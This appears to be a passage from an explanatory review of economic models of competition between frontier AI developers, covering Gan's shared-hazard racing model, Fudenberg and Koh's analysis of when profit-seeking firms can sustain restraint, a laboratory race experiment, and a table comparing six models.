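A developer might race because it ignores its rivals' losses or because it wants the prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these reasons using a model where a catastrophe at one lab destroys every lab's stake. Three labs develop AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it outperforms human scientists in every field. When they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their own joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4 percent chance.

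The labs race partly for the prize and partly because each ignores the other two labs' losses. When Gan removes the prize first, more than 90 percent of the gap in risk closes, but the prize's share depends on which cause Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65 percent of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize explains only 44 percent, and the labs' disregard for one another's losses explains the rest.

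These figures come from a scenario rather than from evidence about real labs. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs from a published forecast, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model's labs chose to race at the assumed speed. The model fit only if the prize was important. The calculation does show that labs can race towards a disaster they would all suffer, even if they know the odds.

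In the model, putting more computing power into safety helps much less than slowing down. If every lab had to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5 percent to 25 percent, the racing labs would still have a 54 percent chance of catastrophe. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit, so Gan expects it to have little effect on speed. A single lab that slows down also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

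In the model, sharing every discovery immediately would remove both causes, because no lab could get ahead and each would face all the danger its own research created. But real labs publish late and withhold some results, and sharing discoveries would help criminals as well as rivals.

### Can the threat of a race prevent one?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

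In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause up to a top speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate below that top speed. Development is safe as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

Whether firms race or hold back depends on the yearly disaster rate and three other numbers. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and safety research moves at a fraction g of top speed. If the risk doesn't depend on how far the firms are ahead of safety research, they can't sustain restraint when the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β). When the rate is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two thresholds, the firms may either race or hold back.

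Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and g is one-half, so the two limits are 5 and 10 percent. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows 10 percent a year until a disaster. If both keep to the speed of safety research, profit grows 5 percent a year and there is no disaster. The table shows what each option is worth to owners who discount the future at 15 percent a year, in multiples of current yearly profit.

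| Yearly disaster rate in a race | Value if both race | Value if both hold back | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Race |
| 7% | 8.3 | 10 | Either |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Hold back |

At 7 percent, both firms would prefer to hold back. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless would lose ground by slowing down alone, and wouldn't remove the danger for long. Each firm can solve this by threatening to race forever if the other ever races ahead. The threat works because both would be worse off in a race. At 3 percent the threat is useless, because both firms want to race. At 12 percent they don't need it, because the danger depends on the most advanced model, so the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

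The firms also have to start in time. If the rate is 7 percent and safety research is already more than about 20 months behind, both firms would rather keep racing than pause until the research catches up.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides a new model until its release can build up a lead before its rival reacts. With a 7 percent disaster rate, the threat of that reaction still restrains firms if models stay hidden for up to 4.7 years, but at 5.5 percent the limit falls to about one year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the period of secrecy. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with such evaluators in late 2026 might help if the evaluators can report how advanced the unreleased models are.

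The firms' idea of a low risk may be very different from the public's. If racing carries a 3 percent risk of disaster each year, the chance of a disaster within twenty years is 45 percent, yet both firms in the model prefer to race. They consider only their own lost profits, and owners who discount the future heavily put little value on profits twenty years away. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted some of society's losses.

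Firms may also race because they underestimate the danger. If the true rate is 7 percent but both firms believe it is 3, they will race, and no threat either makes to the other will stop them. Better research on the danger could then change what they do without a tax or speed limit. But rivalry can make ignorance worse. Suppose five developers estimate the rate at 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 percent. Their average is correct, but the developer with the lowest estimate has the least reason to slow down, and the others then have to decide how to respond to a rival that is racing.

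People may also respond to a race differently from the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove the unsafe choices. A laboratory game can't reproduce the stakes of a real race, but if developers behave this way, a race may be most dangerous when one company thinks it is losing.

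### Why the models disagree

The models use different kinds of harm, which explains much of the disagreement:

| Model | Who pays for the harm? | Can anyone repair it? | What does competition do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | The firms that buy the AI | Mostly, since the accidents are small | Makes buyers spend more on safety than they would choose jointly |
| Choi and colleagues | The developer in part, outsiders for the rest | The developer can stop it by withdrawing the product | Can cause release too early or too late |
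| Pinter | All firms and workers | Saving can rebuild what remains | Wages restrain AI agents, but no firm counts its effect on shared risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Everyone | No | More firms bring more speed and less safety |
| Gan | Every lab loses its stake | No | Makes labs develop AI much faster than they would choose jointly |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms lose all later profit | No | Causes a race at low risk, but can support restraint at higher risk |

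All six agree that firms acting separately can make choices they would jointly regret. The travel agencies regret spending so much on safety, and the racing labs regret going so fast. Both compete with rivals, but a travel agency wins customers by having fewer accidents, while a lab wins its prize by arriving sooner.

The models of irreversible disasters differ mostly in whether rivals can respond to each other. In Gan's model, each lab chooses a fixed share of computing power for the whole race, so no lab can punish another for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any moment, which makes restraint possible between rivals who watch each other closely.

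All the arguments for slowing down also assume that the extra time makes AI safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. In Gan's model, safety research builds up month by month and protects every later AI system. But Gan's model also includes a danger from merely having a powerful AI in use, so if safety research made no progress during a delay, spending longer at each stage would add to that danger.
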